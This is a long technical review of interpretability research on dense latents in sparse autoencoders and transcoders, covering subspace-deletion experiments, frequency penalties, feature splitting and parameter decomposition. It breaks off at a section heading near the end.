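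Each artificial feature was active on about 8% of the examples. Because 20 of them shared a plane, at least one of the 20 was active on more than 80% of the examples, and the projection onto almost any direction in the plane would be non-zero on all of those. A plane shared by many moderately sparse features can therefore have a dense signal, a reproducible subspace and latents that change from run to run.

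The same researchers' results for GPT-2 fit the idea that a looser limit on activity leaves directions less certain. They trained 96 TopK SAEs and called a latent unstable if it recurred in at most 5% of the other runs. As K rose from 32 to 80, the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) likewise reports less overlap between runs when K or the dictionary was larger. These results concern latents in general. The unstable latents in the GPT-2 study were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, less than half the rate for stable ones, so they were not the dense latents.

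Sun and colleagues calculated the angles between the dense subspaces of Gemma 2 2B at each pair of layers. The subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, and changed markedly in the last few layers. Each layer's SAE was trained separately, so agreement across more than ten layers is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Their comparison with sparse latents is less informative. They picked 100 non-dense latents at random in each layer and found that the subspaces were almost perpendicular. But two random samples of 100 from dictionaries of about 16,000 would share fewer than one latent on average, even if the dictionaries were identical. The result would therefore be much the same whether or not the sparse directions persisted from layer to layer.

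### Removing the dense subspace and training again

Sun and colleagues also tested directly whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and found the subspace covered by its dense latents. They then deleted this subspace from every activation vector. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that cover the subspace, the new vector is

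x′ = x − QQᵀx

They trained a new SAE on the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents from the original vectors and trained another SAE on the result. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. The study's introduction makes the stronger claim that "virtually no" dense latents were learned, and the earlier abstract reports no new ones. In all of the SAEs, the number of dense latents stopped changing within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not remove them.

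The TopK design makes this result more impressive. Both SAEs use the same K latents per token, so the densities of all the latents in each SAE add up to K. The activity that the dense latents used to account for therefore had to shift to other latents, and most of it went to sparse latents rather than to new dense ones.

Sun and colleagues conclude that dense latents reflect "intrinsically dense features" in the language model. The argument can be set out as follows:

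1. If training produced dense latents whatever the data contained, deleting one subspace would not prevent a new SAE from learning them.
2. After the deletion of the dense subspace, a new SAE learned far fewer, and deleting a sparse subspace did not have this effect.
3. The dense latents therefore depend on a signal in that part of the activations.
4. Only dense variables can give rise to such a signal.
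5. The subspace therefore contains variables that are themselves dense.

The experiment is good evidence that the signal lies in the activations, but it does not test the assumption that only dense variables could produce that signal. Suppose the subspace holds ten independent variables, each active on 5% of tokens, and the original SAE represents them with ten latents that blend them, each active on 40%. Deleting the subspace of the blends also deletes the ten sparse variables, so the new SAE has nothing left to blend and the dense latents disappear. Deleting some other sparse subspace leaves the ten variables in place, and the dense blends return. Both outcomes match the experiment's results.

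Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling it an open challenge to distinguish truly dense features from "a noisy aggregation of sparse features". Their experiment can't distinguish the two because it compares results with and without a subspace and does not examine what the subspace contains.

The control also has a weakness, because it matches the number of latents but not their activity. A hundred latents with a density of 0.3 contribute 30 to L0, whereas a hundred with a density of 0.001 contribute 0.1. The control shows that not every subspace reduces the number of dense latents when deleted, but it doesn't test the deletion of an equally active group of sparse latents, which would have to include thousands of them.

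Blends may still not explain most dense latents. Giving each variable its own latent would be much sparser than blending them, and doubling the dictionary gave the SAE enough latents to do this, yet dense latents persisted. If they are blends, something must stop the SAE from separating the variables. Crowding could be the reason, since the artificial features in one plane were hard to separate even though each was sparse. But ten sparse variables with ten dimensions to themselves should not be hard to separate.

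The distribution of values inside the subspace could help distinguish a bundle of sparse variables from a single always-active one. If ten independent variables are each active on 5% of tokens, all ten are inactive on about 60% of tokens, and on those tokens the activation vector should have nearly the same position in the subspace. A variable whose value differs on every token would not produce this cluster. The test would be less useful for large bundles, because a hundred variables with the same 5% rate would all be inactive on only 0.6% of tokens.

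The more recent *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by Deng, Jin and colleagues, leaves the dense signal in place and adds a small linear channel beside the SAE. The channel can pass on 24 numbers per token without a sparsity penalty. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, adding it reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The language model was the same, so most of the dense latents at that layer depended on there being no other way to represent their content.

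Deleting the part of the activations that the channel had absorbed raised the model's prediction error 7.5-fold, so the model uses that part. Deng and colleagues conclude that activations contain a dense component that is unsuitable for sparse description. Their result is stronger evidence than the deletion experiment in one respect, because it shows that much of the dense signal fits into 24 dimensions. If that signal were instead made up of sparse variables, they would have to be crowded into those same 24 dimensions.

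But the channel can carry any signal in those 24 dimensions, whether its variables are dense or sparse. Deleting the absorbed component reduced topic classification accuracy from 98.7% to chance. The component could contain many sparse topic labels or one topic variable that always has a value, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show which.

The component also consists largely of the directions in which activations vary most and of entries with unusually large values. Delisle and Tan showed that extreme values at a few tokens can dominate those directions, so high variance does not indicate an always-active variable. Small differences in direction also seem to matter a great deal here. Deleting the 24 directions of greatest variance raised the error only 2.8-fold, although they were geometrically almost identical to the channel's 24 directions.

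### Transcoders have dense latents without the pairs

If opposite pairs come from the way an SAE represents a signed quantity, another method might find dense latents that do not pair up. Anthropic researchers looked for pairs among the ten densest features of their cross-layer transcoder. They joined each feature's writing directions for all the layers into one vector and compared these vectors.

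They found no opposite pairs. The features for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5, so they were more alike than opposite. The best candidates for a pair were a feature for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and another for places where a sentence or clause might end. Their similarity was −0.14, far from the −0.95 or so typical of pairs in Gemma.

The researchers see no logical reason to expect pairs in a transcoder. An SAE has to reconstruct everything in the activation vector, including both ends of any signed quantity, but a transcoder has to reproduce only what the MLP layers add. For example, a layer might respond to a high value of some quantity by raising the scores of certain tokens, and to a low value by changing something unrelated. Two transcoder features could then read opposite ends of that quantity and write in unrelated directions.

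The comparison does not isolate the effect of method, because the language model and the size of the dictionary also differ, and ten features are a small sample. The Anthropic team also compared only writing directions, while the antipodality score includes reading directions as well. Even so, the results suggest that pairing is a property of SAEs with non-negative latents. Density is less likely to be peculiar to SAEs, because it also appears in a dictionary that solves a different problem and has many more features with which to separate a blend.

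## How the level of detail changes measured density

Density depends on a latent's direction, where its zero is, and how finely the dictionary divides a quantity. An SAE can cover an always-active variable with one broad latent or with many narrow ones, each active over a small range of values. The narrow latents are all sparse, even though the variable has a value on every token.

### One position, 64 latents

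Suppose a model reads texts of exactly 1,024 tokens and tracks each token's position. One dictionary might represent position with a single latent that is active on every token, a density of 100%, and whose strength rises from 1 to 1,024. Another might use 64 latents, one for positions 1 to 16, the next for positions 17 to 32, and so on. Each of these is active on 16 of the 1,024 tokens, a density of 1.6%, and its strength gives the position within its range. An analyst who lists every latent with a density above 10% would find one in the first dictionary and none in the second.

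L0 is 1 in both cases, because exactly one position latent is active on each token. The amount of information is also the same, because identifying one of 1,024 equally common positions takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. With a single latent, its strength supplies all 10 bits. With 64 latents, the choice of active latent supplies log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and its strength supplies the other log₂ 16 = 4.

Density fell by a factor of 64, but the explanation is no better and the dictionary is longer. Each latent has a read direction and a write direction, so if activation vectors have 1,000 entries, one latent takes 2,000 numbers and 64 take 128,000. The analyst also has to write 64 labels and notice that they form a sequence.

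Not every representation allows this division. In an SAE with a ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a cutoff along the direction it reads. If the model stores position along a straight line, a latent can be active for all positions above 512, but not for 17 to 32 alone. If position lies along a curve, a cutoff can separate a short stretch, as a straight cut can remove a piece from the edge of a disc. The example is therefore realistic mainly for curved representations, which language models use for some quantities, such as release dates.

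### A penalty on frequent latents

Some training methods reward this kind of division directly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a sparsity penalty to remove frequent latents from JumpReLU SAEs. The usual L0 penalty adds up the densities of all the latents, so for a dictionary of a given size it controls only their mean. A latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 5,000 latents that are each active on one token in 10,000. The penalty therefore does little to prevent frequent latents that help the SAE reconstruct its input.

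The new penalty adds the squares of the densities. Writing pᵢ for the density of latent i, it is, up to constant factors,

Σᵢ pᵢ + (1/f₀) Σᵢ pᵢ²

The squared term is negligible for latents much rarer than the frequency scale f₀ and dominates for latents much more frequent than f₀. When the mean density is fixed, the sum of squares grows with the spread of the densities, while the ordinary penalty stays the same. Smith and colleagues kept the ordinary term because the squared term alone would put too little pressure on very rare latents. With only the squared term, the densities would cluster around their mean, with few low or high ones.

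With f₀ = 0.1, the penalty for a single position latent is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11. The densities of the 64 narrow latents also sum to 1, but their squares sum to only 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64 ≈ 0.0156, so their total penalty is 1 + 0.0156/0.1 ≈ 1.16.

| Position latents | Density of each | Latents above 10% | L0 | Bits for which latent + strength | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 + 10 | 11 |
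| 2 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 + 9 | 6 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0 | 1 | 4 + 6 | 1.63 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 0 | 1 | 6 + 4 | 1.16 |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 10 + 0 | 1.01 |

An SAE could thus avoid about 90% of the penalty by dividing position into 64 ranges, with no change in L0, accuracy or information.

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. It largely eliminated the frequent latents and did not noticeably change the shape of the rest of the density distribution. At a given L0, the new SAEs reconstructed their inputs slightly less accurately than standard JumpReLU SAEs but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

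To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model write an explanation of each latent from example passages and then predict how active the latent would be on other passages. A simple average over latents showed no clear pattern. When the researchers weighted each latent by its frequency, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. At high L0, the new SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose, which is the opposite of the usual trend. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

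Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement, because it might only split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Their weighted score gives some evidence against the simple version of this worry. If a latent were split into 64 pieces exactly as hard to interpret as the original, the pieces would share its weight and the weighted average would not change.

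But a narrow piece can be easier to label than the whole, even if it explains nothing new. A language model might notice that the passages that activate a latent for positions 1 to 16 are all openings of texts, whereas every passage activates the 100% latent. A better score therefore doesn't rule out partitioning.

The commenter who suspected that the frequent latents were directions within a dense subspace, and so should not be split, also asked why the spread of the densities should matter. The new term seemed ad hoc to the commenter, whereas the standard sparsity loss is related to the description length of the activations, which is at least a coherent quantity to minimise. The position example supports this objection because both dictionaries need 10 bits per token, yet their penalties differ by a factor of more than nine.

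The team replied that this kind of harmful splitting was quite plausible, and that they had published the penalty as an idea for others to build on, not as a method they were confident in. But they defended ad hoc training procedures, which have often worked well in machine learning when researchers evaluate the results with a measure of what they care about. The commenter agreed with the principle but doubted that automatic interpretability scores are such a measure. The disagreement remains unresolved, because a score based on how easily a model can label latents does not measure whether the labels match divisions that the network itself makes.

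Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the penalty to remove the dense latents from Gemma Scope 2, its next public set of SAEs. McDougall and colleagues made it a secondary term. Their main penalty squares the gap between the number of latents active on a token and a target number, so it is the same whether one latent represents position or 64 latents divide the job. Only the secondary term is lower when the latent is split.

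An SAE could get an always-active variable below the 10% threshold by dividing it into eleven equal ranges, each with a density of 9.1%. The evaluations in the Gemma Scope 2 paper don't compare SAEs trained with and without the penalty, so they can't show whether this happened. They show that rarer latents remain slightly easier to interpret. The paper says the new SAEs could help with open problems, including better understanding how latents split.

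Finding the pieces of a divided latent afterwards is also difficult. If a broad latent is active on all tokens, every latent in the dictionary is active only where the broad one is, so this criterion cannot identify the pieces. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a dense latent active on 20% of their test tokens. By the same criterion, most of the sparse latents they could interpret seemed to be special cases of it, even though their meanings were unrelated to it. Cao, Nhat and colleagues therefore also require the broad latent's writing direction to point towards the narrower concept.

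Another method, from Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, groups latents that are often active together. It scores each pair by the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. This score is zero for every pair of the 64 position latents because their ranges don't overlap. The method can find a divided variable only if its pieces overlap.

### Feature splitting and canonical units

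A larger dictionary also causes feature splitting, even without a special penalty. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

If splitting stopped at some natural level of detail, density at that level could count as a property of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs find such a level. It calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

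One test of completeness inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction of the activation vector should become more accurate. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the reconstruction should get worse, because the same information is now added twice. The test compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on GPT-2 small. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Inserting latents of this kind tended to improve the reconstruction.

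The remaining latents mostly represented the same information differently. When Leask and colleagues swapped them in for similar latents of the smaller SAE, L0 fell on average. A bigger dictionary therefore both adds information and redivides what was already there. Going from 64 position latents to 128 would only redivide existing information, since each new latent would write in nearly the same direction as an old one.

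To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the writing directions of a first SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 entries. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke up into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the entries, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the latents are not simply sums of these entries.

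Their explanation is that a sparsity penalty rewards combinations. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes, with three equally common colours and three equally common shapes, and colour is independent of shape.

| Dictionary | Latents | Density of each | L0 | Bits per shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 33% | 2 | 1.58 + 1.58 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 11% | 1 | 3.17 |

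Replacing separate latents for "blue" and "square" with one for "blue square" halves L0, although both dictionaries give the same information. Combining variables also lowers density, which is a further problem for density as a measure. Dividing position into ranges lowers density but leaves L0 unchanged. Combining variables requires a larger dictionary, since covering 64 ranges of position and 26 first letters takes 90 latents if the variables are separate and 1,664 if they are combined.

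Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice that should depend on the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Accurate reconstruction of a model's activations would not show that an SAE had found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

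Always-active variables are particularly exposed to splitting. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* treats training as the problem of sharing out a fixed number of latents among features so as to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on tokens where it occurs. The same reduction in Lᵢ lowers the total loss 1,000 times as much for a variable present on every token as for a feature present on one token in 1,000. If dividing the common variable among more latents keeps reducing the loss, training should therefore assign latents to it before learning rare features. In one simulation where only the most frequent feature could benefit from extra latents in this way, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

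The geometry of the data determines whether finer division keeps reducing the loss. When the data lay on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, the loss kept falling as SAEs grew to at least 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre also varied, which the study describes as more realistic, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They had probably learned one latent for each end of each axis, the same arrangement as the opposite pairs of dense latents in Gemma. The study doesn't establish which case applies to real SAEs. In the Gemma 2 2B SAEs tested, few latents pointed in nearly the same direction as another latent, which is some evidence against very fine division there.

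### A character count covered by ten features

The clearest natural example of a quantity divided into ranges comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The prediction depends on the number of characters already in the current line, the line width, and the length of the next word, none of which the input gives directly.

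Ten features in a dictionary of 10 million respond to the number of characters since the last line break, up to 150. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen at higher counts and overlap, so two or three features are active at a time. The average activation vectors for the 150 counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

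| Description of the count | Numbers or features in total | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the curve | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinates in the subspace | 6 | 6 |
| Local features | 10 | 2 or 3 |

Here, dividing the curve among ten latents does have an advantage over using the six coordinates, because fewer parts are active at once. Unlike in the invented example, a single latent could not replace the ten, because it would write along only one direction and lose the curve. The researchers argue that the model itself needs the extra dimensions, because storing 150 counts along one line would require either an enormous range of values or steps too small to tell apart.

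Yet the ten features are not sparse on the text where they matter. Two or three of them are active on each token there, so their densities average 20% to 30%, and at least some must exceed the usual 10% threshold.

The model uses this subspace. Removing it increased the prediction error substantially only when the next token was a line break, and replacing its activations with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) follows a much smaller transformer as it learns to break lines and reports a similar curve. Deleting the character-count subspace made no difference early in training, but it did more damage as the curve formed.

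Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges. They consider this division canonical in some sense, perhaps because the start of the line gives it a fixed anchor, and they see no sign here of the runaway splitting that is possible under the scaling model. This is one variable in one language model, so it doesn't overturn the general result of Leask and colleagues, but it shows that a variable can have a preferred level of detail even if the dictionary as a whole does not.

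Even a stable division into features can make an explanation longer than necessary. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them detect the end of a line by comparing the current count with the line width. A description in terms of features lists the interactions between each count feature and each width feature, up to 100 if there are ten of each. The same comparison can be described in terms of curves, with a head rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A single rotation works for every width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax".

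Clarke and colleagues found smaller examples of quantities that several latents share. In GPT-2 small, five latents together track how far a token is from the start of the last part of a web address. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on "some of" and another on "all of". Their relative strength follows the proportion in between, with the first stronger on "many of" and the second stronger on "almost all of". In an SAE for the same layer with an L0 of 22 instead of 80, a similar group of latents formed much more distinct categories. The limit on how many latents are active, as well as the size of the dictionary, can therefore change how an SAE divides a quantity.

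### When finer division adds information

Splitting a variable improves an explanation if the network treats the pieces differently. But suppose later layers use position only to add 0.002 to the score of a full stop for every token since the start of the text. The effects of all 64 position latents then lie on one straight line, so a single slope describes them, and an analyst who studied each latent separately would measure the same slope 64 times.

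Now suppose the model also raises the score of "Dear" by 3, but only in the first 16 positions. No single slope describes that effect, so a separate latent for positions 1 to 16 is useful. Nothing distinguishes the other 63 latents from one another, so an explanation with two latents, one for position and one for the opening, would still be better than one with 64. All 64 would be worth having only if the model had an unrelated effect for every range. The model would then be using position as the index of a lookup table, and the explanation would have to list the table.

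An analyst can test a division between neighbouring latents by merging them and checking whether one rule still predicts their effects on the output. If it does, the boundary is an artifact of the dictionary. The rotation in Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to this case, because one operation handles the whole range of counts.

The same study also contains a split that seems to add information. Three features were active roughly 20 to 45 characters into the line. One responded at all line widths, another mainly in text with long lines, and the third mainly when the line was close to its limit. The character count alone cannot distinguish these cases, because 30 characters is nearly the end of a 35-character line but less than a third of a 100-character line. The third feature therefore carries information needed to predict a line break. Gurnee and colleagues identified the features by when they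 were active and did not test each one's separate effect on the output.

### The activation threshold and the choice of text

Even with a fixed dictionary, density depends on how strongly a latent must activate to count as active. Most studies count any activation above zero. To reduce noise, Clarke and colleagues required an activation above 1.5 in GPT-2 small. If a position latent's activation rises evenly from 0 to 10 over a text, that cutoff lowers its density from 100% to 85%. If the SAE instead scales the activation to run from 0 to 2 and makes the writing direction five times as long, the latent writes the same vectors, but its density at that cutoff is 25%.

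There are good reasons to ignore weak activity. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but is also weakly active on unrelated words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Counting every value above zero includes these unrelated words in the latent's density, while a high cutoff might also exclude expressions of time that activate the latent only weakly.

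The length of the sampled texts affects the measured density of position-dependent latents. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on sequences of at most 128 tokens, whereas McDougall and colleagues measured densities on sequences of 1,024. If an analyst ran the 64 position latents on texts of 128 tokens, only eight would be active, each with a density of 12.5%. All eight would count as dense, although none of the 64 did on the longer texts.

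The kind of text can matter just as much. A feature that is active from 101 to 150 characters into a line would be active over about a third of a text with 150-character lines and never in a text with 80-character lines. Researchers also differ in whether they include the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. McDougall and colleagues left them out. Clarke and colleagues also left them out for Gemma 2 2B, after finding that many latents were active together on the beginning token.

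## Separating two mechanisms that are both always active

A latent's density depends on the dictionary used to describe the activation vectors, but the network's weights are the same on every input. Researchers can therefore try to divide the weights into mechanisms, meaning parts that do different jobs. If two mechanisms both run on every token, it may be hard to tell which weights belong to which.

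### Dividing weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix of a network as a sum of simple pieces. An early version, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), defined a network's mechanisms as the set of pieces that gives the shortest description of its behaviour per input, averaged over the training data. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach easier to scale but still tested it on toy models, and Bushnaq and colleagues then applied a third version to a whole language model. It writes a matrix W as

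W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the activation vector with v, multiplies u by the result, and adds this to the output. A piece therefore has a read direction v and a write direction u, like a transcoder latent, but it has no threshold. Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the pieces leave out, and training pushes it towards zero. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can represent mechanisms in superposition.

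All the pieces are present in the weights on every input, so "active" needs a new meaning here. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, from the company behind the study, uses the example of a model whose weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that doesn't involve this fact, removing those weights should leave the output unchanged. A second neural network, trained together with the pieces, estimates this for each piece on each token. It assigns a causal importance g between 0 and 1, and the method then multiplies the piece by

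m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1

If g is 1, the piece stays in place whatever r is, but if g is 0, r determines how much of the piece is removed, from none to all of it. The output should stay close to the original for every combination of r values across the pieces. There are too many combinations to test, so training uses both random values and values from an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination.

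Two penalties keep the importances low. The first adds them up, much as L0 counts active latents. The second rises slightly faster than in proportion to how often a piece matters. If every importance is 0 or 1, and the model needs a piece on s of the tokens in a batch, the two penalties together charge the piece

s + ½·s·log₂(1 + s)

The researchers added the second penalty because a single piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms that operate on different tokens. In some decompositions, a piece seemed to do one job when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. With this penalty added, and with the study's batches of 32,768 tokens, a piece that is necessary on half the tokens incurs a total penalty of 4.0 per token, while two pieces that are each necessary on a quarter incur 3.75 together.

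### Why extra capacity does not produce extra pieces

The second penalty could in principle reward needless division, as the penalty on frequent SAE latents does. Replacing one piece that is necessary on every token with 64 pieces that take turns would lower the per-token penalty from 8.5 to 5.5. The requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination hinders this kind of splitting.

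Suppose a mechanism multiplies a number x by 3, and we divide it into one piece for small values of x and one for large values. Each piece has to multiply by 3 on its own. The pieces must add up to the original weight, so a third piece has to contribute −3. When x is small, only the first piece is supposed to be necessary. Removing the other two gives 3x, which is correct, but removing only the third gives 6x. If the first two pieces contribute 1.5 each instead, no correction is required, but both are then necessary on every input, so dividing the mechanism has no benefit.

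Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available pieces. The number in use, meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

They also checked how often a latent or weight piece had several close matches in a larger decomposition, which would suggest feature splitting. This was true of 57% of the latents in a small transcoder but only 2.7% of the weight pieces. This comparison is less convincing than the first, because weight pieces from separate runs don't match well in general. Even when two runs differed only in their random starting point, the average similarity between a piece's write direction and its best match was 0.48, below the 0.5 cutoff for a close match.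 For transcoders it was 0.81.

### The decomposition of a small language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed about 28 million of those parameters, in 24 matrices. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 ended up in use. This count is more inclusive than the one in the capacity test. On an average token, 205 pieces, or 2.1% of those in use, have an importance above zero. Of these 205, 92 are in the last layer and only 19 are in the second.

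The table shows how well the model predicts text when different sets of pieces are kept and Δ is left out. The last column converts each error into the share of the original training after which the model had that same error.

| What remains | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
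| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces thus add up to nearly the original model, but the 205 that count as necessary on an average token leave out a meaningful part of its ability. (A small increase in error corresponds to a lot of training, because a model improves slowly towards the end.)

The results are much worse when the adversary has longer to search. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 with 20 search steps, 3.8 with 80, 25 with 160 and 40 with 320. For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore matter a great deal.

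Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every possible adversary. In a network with superposition, each idle mechanism adds a little noise, and this noise mostly cancels. An adversary could make the noise add up by removing only the idle pieces whose noise is negative. To limit this, the researchers make the adversary use the same choice of pieces for a whole batch in their evaluation. They still believe considerably more robustness is achievable, and don't know how much is enough. The figure of 205 therefore depends on how hard the adversary searched, and training against a stronger one might raise it.

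### An always-active pair that the method isolated

The best evidence that mechanisms can be separated without being rarely used comes from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The dot product of a later token's query and an earlier token's key gives a score, and the higher the score, the more information moves from the earlier token to the later one. Each attention layer in this model has six heads that do this in parallel.

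Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, a head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention there, but other heads in the layer carry out part of the same behaviour. Studying one head at a time would therefore miss part of it, whereas a weight piece can extend across all six heads in the layer.

Queries and keys are both sums over pieces, so each score is a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece:

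score = Σ (v_q · x_later)(u_q · R u_k)(v_k · x_earlier)

R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs. One pair stands out because its query piece is necessary on 96.7% of tokens, its key piece is necessary on 99.8%, and each is the largest piece in its matrix. The weights alone show that in several heads this pair raises the score strongly at short distances and has a weak or negative effect at longer ones.

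The researchers then removed query pieces one at a time. Removing the always-active piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them, while removing any other piece did not visibly change average attention. On individual prompts, removing only this pair's term from the sum eliminated the attention to recent tokens. This is strong evidence that the pair causes the behaviour.

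The query piece also interacts with another key piece, which is necessary on 16% of tokens and responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words. This second pair seems to direct attention back to the last boundary in the text. An always-active piece can therefore take part in a computation that happens only sometimes, and "previous token" describes the first pair better than the query piece alone.

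The researchers suspect their decomposition of the second layer is somewhat faulty, so the result should be treated with caution. The case is also easier than it may seem, because the two always-active pieces are in different matrices and the method did not have to separate them from each other. It had to separate each one from the other pieces in the same matrix, and most of the layer's pieces are active on only a fraction of tokens.

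### Why two always-active pieces can be mixed

The difficulty arises when both pieces are in the same matrix. Put the write directions u₁ and u₂ side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and the read directions v₁ and v₂ as the columns of V. Then for any invertible two-by-two matrix A,

W = UVᵀ = (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ)

The columns of UA and the rows of A⁻¹Vᵀ form a new pair of pieces with exactly the same sum.

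For example, suppose W turns the inputs (a, b) into the outputs (3a, 2b). The obvious way to split W is into one piece that reads a and writes (3, 0) and another that reads b and writes (0, 2). W can also be split into one piece that reads (a + b)/2 and writes (3, 2) and another that reads (a − b)/2 and writes (3, −2). The first output is then 3(a + b)/2 + 3(a − b)/2 = 3a, and the second is 2(a + b)/2 − 2(a − b)/2 = 2b.

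If both pieces are necessary on every token, no part of the training loss distinguishes the two pairs. Both pairs add up to W, and both have two necessary pieces per token, each with a frequency of 100%, so their penalties are equal. Neither pair contains an unnecessary piece, so the removal test never applies. For two pieces, A has four degrees of freedom, but two of them only rescale a piece's read and write directions in opposite ways, which leaves the piece unchanged. The other two remain free. For k always-active pieces, k² − k degrees of freedom remain, or 90 for ten pieces.

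The tie breaks once each input is sometimes zero while the other is not. The table assumes that a and b are independent and non-zero equally often.

| Share of tokens on which each input is non-zero | Necessary pieces per token, original pair | Necessary pieces per token, mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.9998 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

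When a and b are each non-zero on 5% of tokens, mixing them nearly doubles the number of necessary pieces. At 99%, it adds 1%, which a small error elsewhere in the decomposition could outweigh. These figures assume that a and b are active independently. If they are non-zero on exactly the same 5% of tokens, both pairs need 0.10 pieces per token, so two rare mechanisms that are always active together are just as hard to separate as two constant ones.

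A milder ambiguity remains when only one of the pieces is always active. Suppose a is never zero and b is usually zero. One piece could read a + b and write (3, 0), while the other reads b and writes (−3, 2). The outputs are still (3a, 2b), the second piece is still unnecessary whenever b is zero, and the penalties are the same as for the original pair. But an analyst who looked only at the second piece would wrongly conclude that b lowers the first output. Tokens on which b is present and a is absent would resolve the ambiguity. The previous-token query piece is unnecessary on 3.3% of tokens, or about 1,080 per batch, so the training data may contain enough such cases.

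When two mechanisms write in the same direction, the loss can be lower for a decomposition that wrongly combines them into one piece. A network that computes the single number 3a + 2b has a weight matrix with one row, (3, 2), which is already rank-one, so one piece can compute the whole output. If a and b are always non-zero, the study's penalties total 8.5 per token for this single piece and 17 for two separate pieces. If a and b are independent and each is non-zero on 5% of tokens, the totals are 0.665 for the single piece and 0.634 for two, so the loss slightly favours separation. It favours a single piece once each input is non-zero on more than about 12% of tokens.

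### What the limit says about the network

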